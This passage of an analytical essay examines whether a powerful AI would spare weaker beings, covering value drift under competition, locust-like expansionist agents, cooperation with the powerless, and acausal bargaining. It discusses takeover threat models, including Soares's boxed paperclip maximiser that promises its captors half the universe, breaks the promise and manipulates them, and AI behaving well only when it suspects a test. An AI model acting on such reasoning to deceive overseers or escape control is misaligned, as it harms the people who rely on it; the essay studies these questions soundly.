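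The argument starts from the premise that an agent has to express its goals in the concepts it has. Suppose the visitor begins by sorting rocks into ore and everything else. Then it learns chemistry and has to decide whether metal dissolved in seawater counts as ore. Later it learns to make the same metal out of other elements and has to decide whether that counts too. "Ore" could now mean several kinds of thing instead of one, and the visitor's old goal doesn't determine which.

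The next premise is that keeping a narrow goal fixed through such changes burdens an agent. The visitor has to keep translating between its best physics and a rough idea about rocks. It must also keep wanting ore after learning that it wants ore only by accident, and reject changes to its design that would make it more effective but less devoted to ore.

Competition then removes the agents that pay this cost. Imagine two visitors that start with the same equipment. One values growth for its own sake and doubles its equipment every round. The other spends 1% of each round's gain on interpreting and guarding its goal, so its equipment grows by a factor of 1.99. After $n$ rounds, the second has

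$$\left(\frac{1.99}{2}\right)^n$$

times as much as the first. This is about 61% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 1,000. (The 1% is invented.) But if the second visitor only has to pay in the first round, it has 99.5% as much as its rival ever after. Even a tiny cost can be fatal if it recurs, while a one-off cost hardly matters.

Lumpenspace concedes that a mind could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, that no argument would persuade every possible mind, and that a real superintelligence might not care at all whether humans survive. In a reply to a commenter, lumpenspace says the essay doesn't argue that peaceful coexistence is likely. Lumpenspace also accepts that a stupid but powerful AI with access to laboratories and money could do enormous damage, and that most of the near-term danger probably comes from such systems. Lumpenspace denies only that a mind which keeps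 rethinking everything else will hold on to a goal like making paperclips.

So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't help the locals. A visitor that values intelligence might find them interesting for a while, but once it has learned everything about them, it will get more intelligence by covering their fields with computers.

### Values may drift without drifting towards one place

Humans are lumpenspace's main example of intelligence changing an agent's goals. Our ancestors wanted to explore the next valley and gain status. Their descendants built rockets and the Large Hadron Collider, invented an abstract branch of mathematics called category theory, and sometimes became so absorbed in chess that it ruined their lives. Goals that evolution instilled for local reasons can evidently develop into ones that would have been hard to predict from their origins.

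This is decent evidence that values change, but weak evidence that they change in Land's direction. Lumpenspace also mentions monasteries and birth control, and neither does much for growth. Somebody who gives up everything for chess has found another narrow goal and stuck to it, rather than come to value intelligence in general.

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends a weaker view in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that fits these examples better. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and "diagonality", her name for the claim that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases. She thinks beliefs and values are entangled, so an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but different agents needn't end up with the same values.

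Taylor points out that an animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have a social animal's values, and one that can't do mathematics won't care about the beauty of a proof. She also doubts that a mind can carry its old values into new concepts unchanged. Suppose you have a map of a house, then discover that the house has more rooms than you thought and that they connect differently. There may be several ways to stretch the old map to fit. In her view, moving from Newton's physics to Einstein's is like this, and so is moving a goal from one picture of the world to another.

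Another of her arguments is that the line between beliefs and values is partly arbitrary. An agent chooses by multiplying probabilities by utilities, so we can raise the probability of some possible world $w$ and lower the value of everything that happens in it by the same factor $k(w)$:

$$P'(w)\propto P(w)\,k(w),\qquad U'(o,w)=\frac{U(o)}{k(w)}$$

An agent's choices stay the same if the odds it gives a state are multiplied by some factor and the value it places on outcomes in that state is divided by the same factor. Suppose a visitor thinks there is a 50% chance that the river will flood. Mining the valley yields 100 tonnes if it stays dry and nothing if it floods, while mining the hill yields 40 either way. The visitor chooses the valley, which has an expected yield of 50 tonnes against 40 for the hill. A second visitor thinks a flood is twice as likely as dry weather, but cares only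 half as much about ore it gets during a flood. For this visitor the valley is worth $\frac13\times100\approx33$ and the hill $\frac13\times40+\frac23\times20\approx27$, so it makes the same choice, and the ratio between the options is still 5 to 4. Since intelligence clearly changes beliefs, Taylor thinks it would be strange if it didn't also change values.

She rightly considers this one of her weaker arguments. It shows that an observer can't tell from the two visitors' choices which one has the odd beliefs and which has the odd values. But an engineer who opened them up might still find beliefs stored in one place and values in another.

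Taylor gets a better model from *logical induction*, a theoretical method for a reasoner that can't work out every consequence of what it knows. A market of betting programs sets the reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements. Two such reasoners may settle on permanently different probabilities for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. But neither keeps its initial probabilities, because each keeps adjusting them to fit its other beliefs. She suspects that part of an agent's values behaves like this.

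Taylor and a commenter have both guessed how strongly intelligence influences values, expressing it as an angle from Land's diagonal. Taylor's rough guess is only 3 degrees, although she says it's unclear what question this number answers. The commenter, who thinks an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have almost any coherent goal, suggests 60 degrees. Nobody has explained how to measure the angle, so neither figure deserves much weight.

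If Taylor is right, kindness is no more likely than making paperclips to survive as an agent's goal. An agent that cares about every being with interests has to decide what counts as a being, what counts as an interest, and whether a perfect copy of a dead being is the same being. These concepts seem harder to preserve through a scientific revolution than the concept of a paperclip.

### Wanting intelligence only as a means

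The most obvious objection to lumpenspace is that an agent doesn't have to value intelligence to pursue it. A visitor that ultimately wants as much ore as possible also wants to be clever and powerful in the meantime. It can double its equipment every round, just like a visitor that loves growth, and put off deciding what counts as ore until it has finished growing. Keeping the goal would then be close to a one-time setback.

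Lumpenspace agrees that a paperclip maximiser can do science "for now", but thinks this doesn't settle which agents will last, because selection also tests whether an agent's motives survive reflection, new concepts and unforeseen problems. Real neural networks are messy and don't keep a utility function separate from the rest of their thinking.

The point about messiness is fair, because a messy network may not meet the conditions under which agents provably protect their goals. But the reply doesn't show that an agent would give up its goal because it arose by accident. One commenter answers that he knows his own values are an accident of evolution and still cares about them.

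A visitor that values intelligence also has a translation problem. Another commenter points out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, because there is always more mathematics to explore, in more directions. Somebody has to decide whether a mind that proves a billion dull theorems is more intelligent than one that proves ten deep ones. "More intelligence" is at least as vague as "more ore", so an agent that wants it may have to do the same work to translate its goal.

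A better reason to expect a recurring disadvantage is that ambitious agents keep building successors. The visitor that wants ore has to check that each new version of itself still wants ore. A visitor that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip the checks and upgrade sooner each time, though nobody knows how much time this would save. This would favour agents that are relaxed about being replaced, whose successors might want anything that helps them spread, rather than agents that value intelligence as such.

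Valuing intelligence for its own sake can also put an agent at a disadvantage. The curious visitor that digs test pits for the joy of discovery collects less ore where there is little to find, and a visitor that loves thinking will sometimes think when it should be building. If competition is harsh enough, it should favour agents that think exactly as much as helps them compete.

### Ants and other simple competitors

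Agents may be able to succeed with very little thinking. A commenter on the essay points to ants, which are very successful because they suit their surroundings, even though evolution improves them slowly. Small artificial agents might need almost no resources to replicate, and might copy useful tricks from each other far more reliably than DNA allows. Huge numbers of them could then beat a few very clever agents by being quicker and more varied.

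Lumpenspace replies that ants aren't competing with us to control the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Even if that is true, ants don't have to defeat humans to count as evidence. They have done well alongside us for as long as we have existed, so selection evidently doesn't drive everything towards intelligence, even on a planet where the most intelligent species is also the most powerful.

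A different commenter generalises the objection, arguing that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence that isn't useful enough to justify that energy. This might explain why evolution took so long to produce humans. Intelligence has been an advantage whenever it opened up a new source of energy, but there may not always be another one to find. Once agents have invented everything worth inventing, selection might favour the simplest machine that can cross space, copy itself and use up whatever energy it finds.

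Defenders of intelligence answer that it brings in resources as well as using them, and that humans have gained far more than their brains use. Taylor expects simple and clever agents to fill different niches, and any side that wins a war to have some very clever ones. Lumpenspace says that intelligence is the capacity to think hard when this is useful, and doesn't require thinking hard all the time.

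That last answer is a larger concession than necessary. An agent that thinks hard only when thinking is useful treats thought as a means to something else, as Omohundro and Bostrom originally described it. Selection may well favour intelligent agents, but that doesn't show that it favours agents that want intelligence for its own sake.

### A winner with nobody left to beat

Competition can also end, because a visitor that wants only ore could get far enough ahead to disable every rival and become a singleton. Having a silly goal would then no longer put it at a disadvantage. Lumpenspace calls this possibility the real crux and accepts that it could happen.

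The reply is that a singleton needs more and more intelligence, because it still has to repair itself, run a solar system, control its descendants and guard against dangers it can't fully predict. In the comments, lumpenspace compares singletons to Rome, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire, each of which dominated a smaller world. Britain was intensely inventive at its height and helped start the Industrial Revolution. Then it stagnated and the empire broke up, and its parts carried on competing.

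A singleton already has plenty of reasons to want intelligence as a means, and the need to stay intelligent adds another. The empires are also poor models for a singleton, because they all had neighbours or rivals, and their rulers, like Millidge's pharaoh, couldn't send copies of themselves to run the provinces.

Competition among a machine's own copies is a more serious worry. If the visitor has a trillion copies and one of them, through a copying error, puts a little more effort into copying itself, that copy's descendants will slowly outnumber the rest, and selection will have started again inside the singleton. The visitor can prevent this by comparing its copies with a stored original, as long as the comparison takes few resources and the checkers don't develop errors themselves. Whether a singleton can keep its goal therefore depends largely on how reliably it can copy itself and catch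 mistakes.

The visitor's values would also have to change soon enough to help the locals. If the visitor's love of ore took a million years to wear away, the locals would be dead long before then.

### Is this an argument against orthogonality?

Some readers of the essay thought it attacked a view nobody holds, since even the strong form of the orthogonality thesis on Arbital is only about which agents can exist. One commenter took the strong form to be about someone who understands intelligence deeply and designs a mind from scratch, perhaps in a universe with no competitors. Which goals prevail when minds compete is a separate question, and the commenter thought some would obviously do better than others.

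This is correct as a point about definitions, since Lumpenspace could be right about every contest between real agents without refuting the thesis. But people also use the thesis to argue that a powerful AI will have a goal like paperclips, and Lumpenspace's essay is relevant to that prediction. Taylor says she has often seen people argue this way. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* warns that treating what is possible as likely could make hostile AI seem more probable than it is, and lead people to give work on it too much priority.

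It also lists five observations that would count against its view:

- Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts.
- Systems that can modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that aim for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
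- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AIs.
- A singleton locks in a thin goal before selection can act on it.

Lumpenspace deserves credit for writing these down, but the opposite observations would do little to support Land. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be surprised if an AI abandoned its training target, because they expect training to instil goals that nobody intended. Even an AI that wanted only ore would gather resources and keep its options open. An AI that went on expanding its abilities after this had stopped helping with anything else it wanted would better support Land's view.

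### Can good values keep up?

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would survive a very long period of competition. He distinguished the values that direct work from the workers who do it. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children don't have to be good at fighting. Humans may likewise become much worse workers than AIs, but human values could still compete if capable AIs acted on them.

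Carlsmith also distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so they have a shared reason to reach an agreement. He is therefore fairly optimistic that better technology will help agents avoid this kind of waste. The problem is harder when one side likes what the other considers waste.

Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is roughly that good values don't inherently put an agent at a disadvantage, because it can copy whatever its rivals do. A utilitarian might compete with a paperclip maximiser by gathering resources in the same way. They would behave differently only at the end, when the utilitarian made happy minds and the maximiser made paperclips.

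Carlsmith's main counterexample is a locust-like agent that wants only to expand and consume. Suppose burning most of a galaxy would get an agent to the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser both want to use galaxies for something, so they would agree not to burn them for speed. The locust has no use for a galaxy except to burn it, so the other two have nothing to offer it in exchange for slowing down.

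Whether other agents can keep up with locusts depends partly on whether they can put off getting what they want. A paperclip maximiser can wait a billion years before it makes a single paperclip. Concern for particular living beings is much harder to postpone. In the ore example, killing the locals yields 100 tonnes and sparing them yields 90. Suppose two visitors each start with equipment worth 100 tonnes, turn everything they mine into more equipment, and find another thousand locals wherever they expand. The ruthless one grows by a factor of 2 each round and the one that spares them by 1.9:

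| | Locals everywhere | Locals only in the first place |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 rounds | 60% | 95% |
| After 100 rounds | 0.6% | 95% |

Each figure is what the sparing visitor has as a share of what the ruthless one has. Being kind lowers that share only slightly if inhabited places are rare, but in the long run it reduces the share to almost nothing if they are common.

A utilitarian visitor could avoid this disadvantage by killing the locals and creating many more happy beings later. It might give every being's interests equal weight and still decide this was best. So the kind of universal caring that competes most easily may be one that does nothing to help the beings already there.

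The outcome also depends on how easy territory is to defend. If attackers need twice the resources defenders do, the sparing visitor is still safe after ten rounds, when it has 60% of its rival's resources. After 100 rounds it is safe only if attackers need about 170 times as much. Carlsmith is amused by how confidently people tell him about space warfare. One commenter on his talk thinks defence in space is about 80% likely to be easier than attack, because everything is so far apart that whoever arrives first can hold a place with a small fraction of the resources there. On that estimate, ignoring the locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The same commenter admits that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge.

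Even if defence is easy, a locust could reach unclaimed galaxies first. This advantage shrinks if spacecraft soon approach the speed of light, because burning more fuel then saves very little time.

Good agents may also be handicapped by refusing to lie or steal, or by stopping to think about whether a plan would cause suffering while a less careful rival goes ahead. But which agent wins depends on the environment. As Carlsmith says, a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. He also admits that the locust is a slightly unfair example, because he could search all possible values for one that beats the others, and a real competition may never produce a pure locust. He thinks competition may still push agents in that direction, since each time an agent starts to want power for its own sake, it could gain a small advantage.

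Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that a world of locusts would have some value. The locusts would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships and fight each other, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, they might be conscious too. Some people hope that they would also be cooperative, even loving. Carlsmith doubts this, because locusts would have a reason to be nice to each other but not to the weak.

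He concludes that the best futures probably require somebody to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing too powerful. This frightens him, because power on that scale could also produce a tyranny or a world where nothing new happens. Whoever held that power would have no competitors left, and how it treated the locals would depend entirely on the values it already had.

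## Whether cooperation extends to those with nothing to offer

Rivals that can't easily defeat each other often do better by cooperating, and a clever agent should notice this. It may therefore treat well any agents that can reward or punish it. Some people conclude that a clever enough agent will treat everybody well, but once a powerful visitor has learned what the locals know, they can no longer reward or punish it. Anyone who expects cooperation to protect the locals has to explain why a bargain among the powerful would include them.

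### What retaliation is worth

The standard model of cooperation is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets $R=3$. If both defect, each gets $P=1$. If only one defects, the defector gets $T=5$ and the other gets $S=0$. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

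Repetition can change this. Suppose the players keep meeting, and each gives the next round a weight $\delta$ compared with the present one, perhaps because the game might end. Both cooperate until somebody defects, and after that they defect forever. A player that always cooperates gets $3+3\delta+3\delta^2+\dots=3/(1-\delta)$. One that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

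$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\ge T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}=\frac{5-3}{5-1}=\frac12$$

Two entirely selfish players can cooperate indefinitely, as long as the next round matters at least half as much to them as this one.

If one of the players is too weak to retaliate effectively, it can still stop cooperating after a betrayal, but the stronger player then takes most of what it wants by force and gets 3.5 a round instead of 1. Replacing $P$ with 3.5 gives $\delta\ge 2/1.5\approx1.33$. No weight below 1 is enough, so the stronger player does better by betraying, however patient it is. It gets 5 at once and 3.5 in every later round, compared with 3 a round from cooperating.

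Smaller differences in power make cooperation harder without ruling it out. Cooperation requires $\delta$ to be at least 0.67 if retaliation leaves the stronger player with 2 a round, and at least 0.8 if it leaves 2.5. If the stronger player still gets 3 or more under retaliation, it gains nothing by cooperating. This is one reason Millidge lists roughly equal power among his conditions.

Somebody else could retaliate on the weaker player's behalf. If outsiders reduce the betrayer's payoff by 2 a round, from 3.5 to 1.5, cooperation is possible again with $\delta$ above about 0.57. But the outsiders need a reason to intervene. They might join forces against an agent that betrays its equals, because they could be next. An agent that only robs the helpless is much less of a threat to them.

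### Promising shares to rivals

An agent that doesn't yet know how strong it will be may have a selfish reason to be generous. Suppose two visitors, A and B, are racing for control of an entire planet, and A has a 60% chance of winning to B's 40%. Each values a share $s$ of the planet at $\sqrt{s}$, so it gains less from each additional part of the planet.

If the winner keeps everything, the race is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. A would rather have any guaranteed share above $0.6^2=36\%$, and B any share above $0.4^2=16\%$. These minimum shares add up to 52%, so the two can agree in advance to divide the planet whoever wins, with 48% left to bargain over. It works like insurance, because each gives up part of its winnings to avoid ending up with nothing. (If every mine were worth as much as the last, A would hold out for 60% and B for 40%. Insurance would then be useless to them, though they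 could still save the cost of a fight.)

In general, a rival with a chance $p$ of winning will settle for any share of the planet above $p^2$. One with a 1% chance would accept just over a ten-thousandth. The locals have no chance of winning, so neither visitor has to promise them anything.

Afterwards, this kind of deal can easily pass for kindness. If A wins and hands over 40% of the planet, it does so only in exchange for the share it would have received if it had lost, but an observer sees generosity to a defeated rival. An agent that cared about B or the locals would give them something even if they had no chance of winning. How a winner treats its former rivals is therefore weak evidence of whether it cares about anyone, and a much better test is how it treats those who were never in the race.

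Even that test can mislead, because B might care about the locals and make their safety a condition of cooperating with A. A would then spare them because B already cared about them, without caring about them at all itself.

Another problem is that B can't force A to hand anything over once A has won. A selfish winner has a reason to keep its promise only if B would have refused the deal with an agent that was going to break it, so B must be able to tell beforehand whether an agent will keep its promise.

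Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that humans couldn't make their cooperation depend on whether an AI will keep its side of a deal. In his example, humans have locked a paperclip maximiser in a box, and it offers them half the universe for letting it out. They can't read its mind well enough to tell whether it will keep its promise, but they put the chance at 50%. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than they can expect from the next AI, so they release it. They would have released it whether or not it was going to keep its promise, and it gets twice as many paperclips by breaking it.

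Paying its captors would be worthwhile for the AI only if they understood it well enough to tell whether it really would pay, and released it only in that case. Soares thinks that people who understood minds that well could build a friendly AI instead. In practice, he expects the paperclip maximiser to manipulate its captors long before they reach a bargain. The locals would have the same trouble even if they still had something to sell, because the visitor understands them far better than they understand it.

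### People who can never contribute

Philosophers have long worried about what happens to the weak if cooperation depends on having something to offer. In the eighteenth century, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were "incapable of all resistance" and could never make us feel their resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but they would have no claim to justice and no right to property.

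Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, notes Hume's unease that European settlers in the Americas had been tempted to see the native peoples as too powerless to be owed justice, and had often treated them without justice or even humanity. A rule that excludes the powerless also gives the strong a reason to exaggerate how powerless others are.

The problem still troubles people who think of justice as rules that benefit everyone who cooperates. David Gauthier, who defended a theory of this kind, accepted that it excludes animals and people born with severe disabilities. Peter Vanderschraaf tried to include them by using a game in which selfish people help those who can do nothing in return. Sugden explains the idea with a simpler game of his own, modelled on the collections some British workers held for sick colleagues before the welfare state.

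In each round of Sugden's game, one worker falls ill and the others decide whether to contribute. Workers who refuse lose their good standing, and the others won't help them until they have contributed again. Suppose the game also includes people who can never contribute, and its rule is that they are always in good standing. Anyone who refuses to help them then loses help when ill, so selfish workers help them.

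As an invented example, suppose a group has ten workers who can contribute and two people who never can. One of the twelve, chosen at random, falls ill each round. Each contribution leaves the giver 1 unit worse off and the ill person 3 units better off. On average, a worker is ill in one round out of twelve, and then gains 27 units if the other nine workers all contribute. Another worker is ill in nine rounds out of twelve, and one of the people who can't contribute is ill in the remaining two.

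| Rule | Average gain per round for each worker |
|---|---|
| No collections | 0 |
| Help only those who can contribute | $27/12-9/12=1.50$ |
| Help everyone | $27/12-11/12\approx1.33$ |

Everybody is better off with the inclusive rule than with no collections, and no worker gains by breaking it alone. So selfish people can keep such a rule going. But all ten workers would gain if they agreed to drop the other two.

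Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, makes this objection to Vanderschraaf. In Vanderschraaf's game, most people spend some of their time unable to act, and while they can't tell who will recover, they have good reason to help everyone in that position. Even someone who always has to share with people who can't act gains from the inclusive rule if they are unable to act more than about 29% of the time. Once people can identify those who will never recover, they no longer have this reason to include them. Punishing those who refuse to share doesn't solve the problem, because the right punishments can sustain almost any behaviour, and selfish people would have no reason to choose punishments that made them share more than they needed to.

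Eriksson also considers arguments that everyone contributes something. Stephen Hawking was severely disabled and made great contributions to physics. Others may offer love or trust, or at least obey the law. She agrees that many people have more to offer than others assume, but none of these suggestions covers everyone. For example, rewarding people for obeying the law is only worthwhile if they could do serious damage by breaking it.

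*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes between the complaint that such theories can't protect the vulnerable and the complaint that they don't guarantee protection. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first by showing that protection is possible. But the rule that excludes the vulnerable can be just as stable as the one that includes them, so someone who thinks all or most capable agents will protect the weak still has to explain why those agents would choose the inclusive rule.

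Greater intelligence may make cooperation with those who have nothing to offer harder to explain, because an agent that can predict who will be useful later has less reason than humans do to include anyone as a precaution.

### Cooperating without contact

So far the agents have been able to meet. Some decision theorists think that agents can also cooperate when they never communicate and neither can affect the other, which is called *acausal cooperation*.

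The simplest case is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program in separate rooms. Each copy can work out that the other will reason the same way and reach the same decision. Either both will cooperate and get 3 each, or both will defect and get 1 each, so it makes sense to cooperate.

The players needn't be exact copies. If a player expects the other to make the same choice with probability $q$, cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $q+5(1-q)$. Cooperating is better if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. Critics reply that the other player's decision doesn't depend causally on yours, so defecting gets you more whatever they choose. This dispute is unresolved, but if the critics are right, acausal cooperation can't protect anyone.

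Civilisations too far apart ever to exchange a signal might still be able to trade, though this is disputed. For example, one that loves animals could make a few beautiful paperclips, expecting a distant civilisation that loves paperclips to look after some animals in return.

This seems circular, since each side will cooperate only if the other does. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, points to a result in logic called Payor's lemma, which gets round the problem. Let $x$ be the statement that everyone in some group cooperates, and let $\Box x$ mean that $x$ is provable. Suppose the members have a policy that makes $\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x$ provable. Roughly, they will all cooperate if they can prove that a proof of their cooperation would lead to it. Then:

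1. If $x$ is true, so is $\Box x\to x$. A proof of $x$ can therefore be turned into a proof of $\Box x\to x$, which gives $\Box x\to\Box(\Box x\to x)$.
2. The policy takes us from $\Box(\Box x\to x)$ to $x$, so we now have $\Box x\to x$.
3. We have just proved $\Box x\to x$, which means that $\Box(\Box x\to x)$ is true.
4. By the policy, $x$ is true, and everyone in the group cooperates.

No agent had to simulate another, and the reasoning ended after a few steps. The proof shows that a group of agents can settle on a norm without making contact, but it works just as well if $x$ means "we all cooperate with each other and take what we like from everyone else". Whether the norm covers beings outside the group depends on how the agents define $x$.

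Soares describes an agent of this kind facing a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates whatever the agent does, so the agent defects and gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3. The locals are in much the same position, because the visitor's decision about them doesn't change how they can help or harm it.

There is an exception if the agent also expects to meet enough strangers that cooperate only with those who would spare a rock. Exploiting a rock gains the agent 2, but it loses 2 each time a stranger defects against it as a result, so it spares rocks if it expects to meet more of these strangers than rocks. In Soares's example, the strangers make up 90% of its encounters, and it cooperates with the rocks. He doubts that the real universe is like this, because he thinks it unlikely that all such strangers together could offer enough to make up for the loss of half the universe.

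### Norms that distant civilisations might share

Critch is more hopeful about what distant agents would agree on. He thinks there may be some norms that nearly all civilisations would support, so it is a mistake to concentrate on deals between two particular ones. His best candidate is respect for boundaries. A cell has a membrane, a family has a fence round its garden and a computer network has a firewall. In each case, an outsider should get consent before crossing. Similarly, a civilisation should get consent before it visits another planet, so the visitor broke this norm when it landed.

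He doesn't claim it would have obeyed. He strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't discover and follow such norms automatically, and points out that humans often treat each other badly despite having them. One review of *Acausal normalcy* adds that agents with less to fear from others have less reason to join in, and that nobody knows who the relevant "others" are. Humans may not be advanced enough to count, or they may count as defectors because of how they treat animals, in which case others may feel free to treat them the same way.

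In a 2026 follow-up, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch tries to work out what some of the norms would be. If two people have to meet in Paris tomorrow and can't contact each other, both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Economists call this a Schelling point. Critch asks what a huge variety of civilisations would say if each had to call stealing "good" or "bad" and was trying to give the most common answer. He thinks they would say "bad", because it's easy to see how a civilisation benefits from secure possessions and hard to imagine one that supports itself by theft.

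He's probably right about that, but the locals may not benefit. His definition of stealing covers only victims "capable of mutual coordination" and excludes predation and parasitism that everyone has come to expect, so a cow doesn't qualify as a victim. The locals can talk and make plans, so they probably qualify, but a visitor could reply that they can't coordinate with something like itself.

A commenter on Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objects that some civilisations could agree that stealing from their own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch anticipates such civilisations in the essay, and says they already accept the norm against stealing among themselves and could see that larger groups need it too. This is a good reply if the outsiders are strong enough to steal back, since two civilisations that rob each other waste a great deal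 on guards. It's less convincing if the outsiders are helpless, because nobody needs to guard against them. Critch also says that a civilisation may recognise the common answer without endorsing or acting on it.

The visitor might still hesitate because it can't be sure it is the strongest agent around. Suppose that, with probability $q$, a stronger being will later take everything from anyone who killed the weak and leave everyone else alone. Killing the locals yields 100 tonnes of ore and sparing them yields 90, so a visitor that cares only about ore spares them if $100(1-q)<90$, or $q>0.1$.

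But 10% is a high probability for one particular story about a stronger being. Soares raises a similar objection to the hope that an AI will behave well in case it is being tested in a simulation: whoever runs the simulation might just as well reward it for being good at getting what it wants, or for making corkscrews. An agent that is almost certain nothing stronger exists also has little reason to worry.

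### A compromise between everyone's values

Some people take acausal cooperation further and expect the agents who practise it to converge on a single compromise between their values. If each one pursued only its own goals, they would all miss gains from trade. So each should work out what the others want, as best it can, and pursue a weighted mixture:

$$U^*=\sum_i b_i U_i$$

Here $U_i$ is what agent $i$ wants and $b_i$ is its bargaining weight, which depends on how much it can do for the others. On this view, an agent's own values should have only a small effect on what it does, because it is one of a vast number of agents.

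This would be a remarkable convergence, but only in what the agents do. A paperclip maximiser that looks after animals as its side of a trade still wants only paperclips, and it would stop looking after them if it no longer expected anything in return.

Beings with no bargaining power have $b_i=0$, so their own wishes don't enter the compromise. They get weight only if some of the bargainers care about them. Suppose all the bargainers value ore as the visitor does, and those with a quarter of the bargaining power also give each local a weight of 0.1. The compromise then gives each local a weight of 0.025, or 25 for all thousand locals. This is more than the ten tonnes gained by killing them, so every party to the compromise spares them. If the bargainers who care have only 5% of the bargaining power, the locals' total weight is 5 and the visitor kills them.

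So a compromise makes callous agents treat the locals better, but it also weakens the concern of agents that already cared. Agents that would have given each local a weight of 0.1 now give only 0.025, because they have to accommodate what the others want. The outcome depends on how many of the powerful agents cared to begin with, and on whether any of them want the weak to suffer, since that preference would count against the locals.

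Some supporters guess that reducing suffering would do well in a compromise, because hardly any moral view opposes it. This might be enough if helping took no resources. An agent that wants ore doesn't oppose the locals' happiness either, but it still wants the land they live on.

Soares accepts that kind, distant aliens might help humans indirectly. An AI that killed everyone might first scan people's brains and store the scans, in case it later met aliens who would trade for them. The aliens might then give those people somewhere to live. Soares attributes this to the aliens' compassion, not to any willingness by the AI to cooperate. Friendly beings who want to do good may also achieve more with the same resources in places where they don't have to outbid a paperclip maximiser.

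### Rules that reach further than they need to

The best reply to this is that agents rarely apply a rule only where it benefits them. Hume thought people disapprove even of their own injustice because "the general rule reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". Sugden uses this to explain how the sick workers' scheme could come to include everyone. "Everyone who is not sick should contribute" easily becomes "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Once people expect each other to follow the wider rule, those who break it lose standing and others resent them, and following it soon feels like a duty.

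Societies have extended something like cooperation to people with nothing to offer. In Hume's time, English parishes had to support the destitute and care for pauper children, and local property owners paid for it. Many countries now support people who will never be able to work. Taxpayers could save money by excluding these people, but they mostly don't try to.

A wider rule can last among selfish agents only if they would lose more than they gain by excluding people. In the example with twelve people, each worker gains about 0.17 a round if the group drops the two who can't contribute. If each worker lost more than that in identifying the two and agreeing on a new rule, even selfish workers would keep the old one. Humans often face such obstacles. Disabilities are hard to assess, people fear being excluded next, and any change to the rules can start a quarrel. Powerful AIs could probably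 assess who can contribute and agree on an exception with little effort, so the same rule would be less secure among them.

Otherwise, enough of the agents must want to keep the wider rule even though they'd gain by narrowing it. They might value the rule for its own sake, or care about the people it protects. An agent that follows it only out of habit will drop it once it notices that it would gain from an exception. The agents who value the rule also need enough power to stop the rest from changing it, and they have to pass that attitude on to their successors.

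Hume thought humans would treat helpless creatures gently out of sympathy. In his view, a father looks after his children out of natural affection, and our humanity leads us to relieve misery, without any need for a bargain. If he was right, the parishes relied on more than a rule of cooperation, because the people who extended the rule already felt something for those it had left out. A visitor without even slight sympathy would have no reason to extend it.

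## Whether a little care survives strong optimisation

Suppose the visitor has slight sympathy for the locals, enough to give up a billionth of what it owns for them but no more. That could still save them if they need only one planet and the visitor will soon have a galaxy. In the comments under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he and Christiano argued about whether AIs are likely to have even this much sympathy, and whether it would do people any good.

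### What Soares claimed and what Christiano disputed

Soares thinks that wanting others to have what they enjoy is as much a product of human brains as his own taste for vanilla ice cream. He wants everyone else to have the ice cream they like, and aliens to have whatever aliens enjoy, but he doesn't think this wish is any likelier to turn up in other minds because it is about others. An ant queen, for example, wouldn't wish us well just because we wished her well. He thinks people misunderstand him when he says that AIs need human values, because they hear him asking for AIs that share his taste in ice cream. If he believed that AIs would naturally care about others getting what they enjoy, he writes, he would be much keener on building them quickly.

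Christiano didn't dispute any of this. He objected to the impression he got from Soares's stories that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all just to use their atoms. Pseudokindness is also narrower than the values Soares had in mind. It covers only weak agents that already exist, and Christiano's argument requires only a very small amount of it.

Humans are the only intelligent minds we can examine, and they have that trace of care. Most people care slightly about what cows want, as well as liking the look of cows in a field. They kill cows for beef but wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small gain, and Christiano thinks humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on what weak creatures want. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Anyone that confident needs a reason to expect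 AIs to be a million times less kind than humans, the only example we have.

He also thinks a messy mind has many chances to be kind. To use invented numbers, if a mind has 1,000 independent preferences and each has a 0.1% chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is $1-0.999^{1000}\approx63\%$. If the preferences were not independent and all came from the same quirk of training, the chance would be much nearer to 0.1%.

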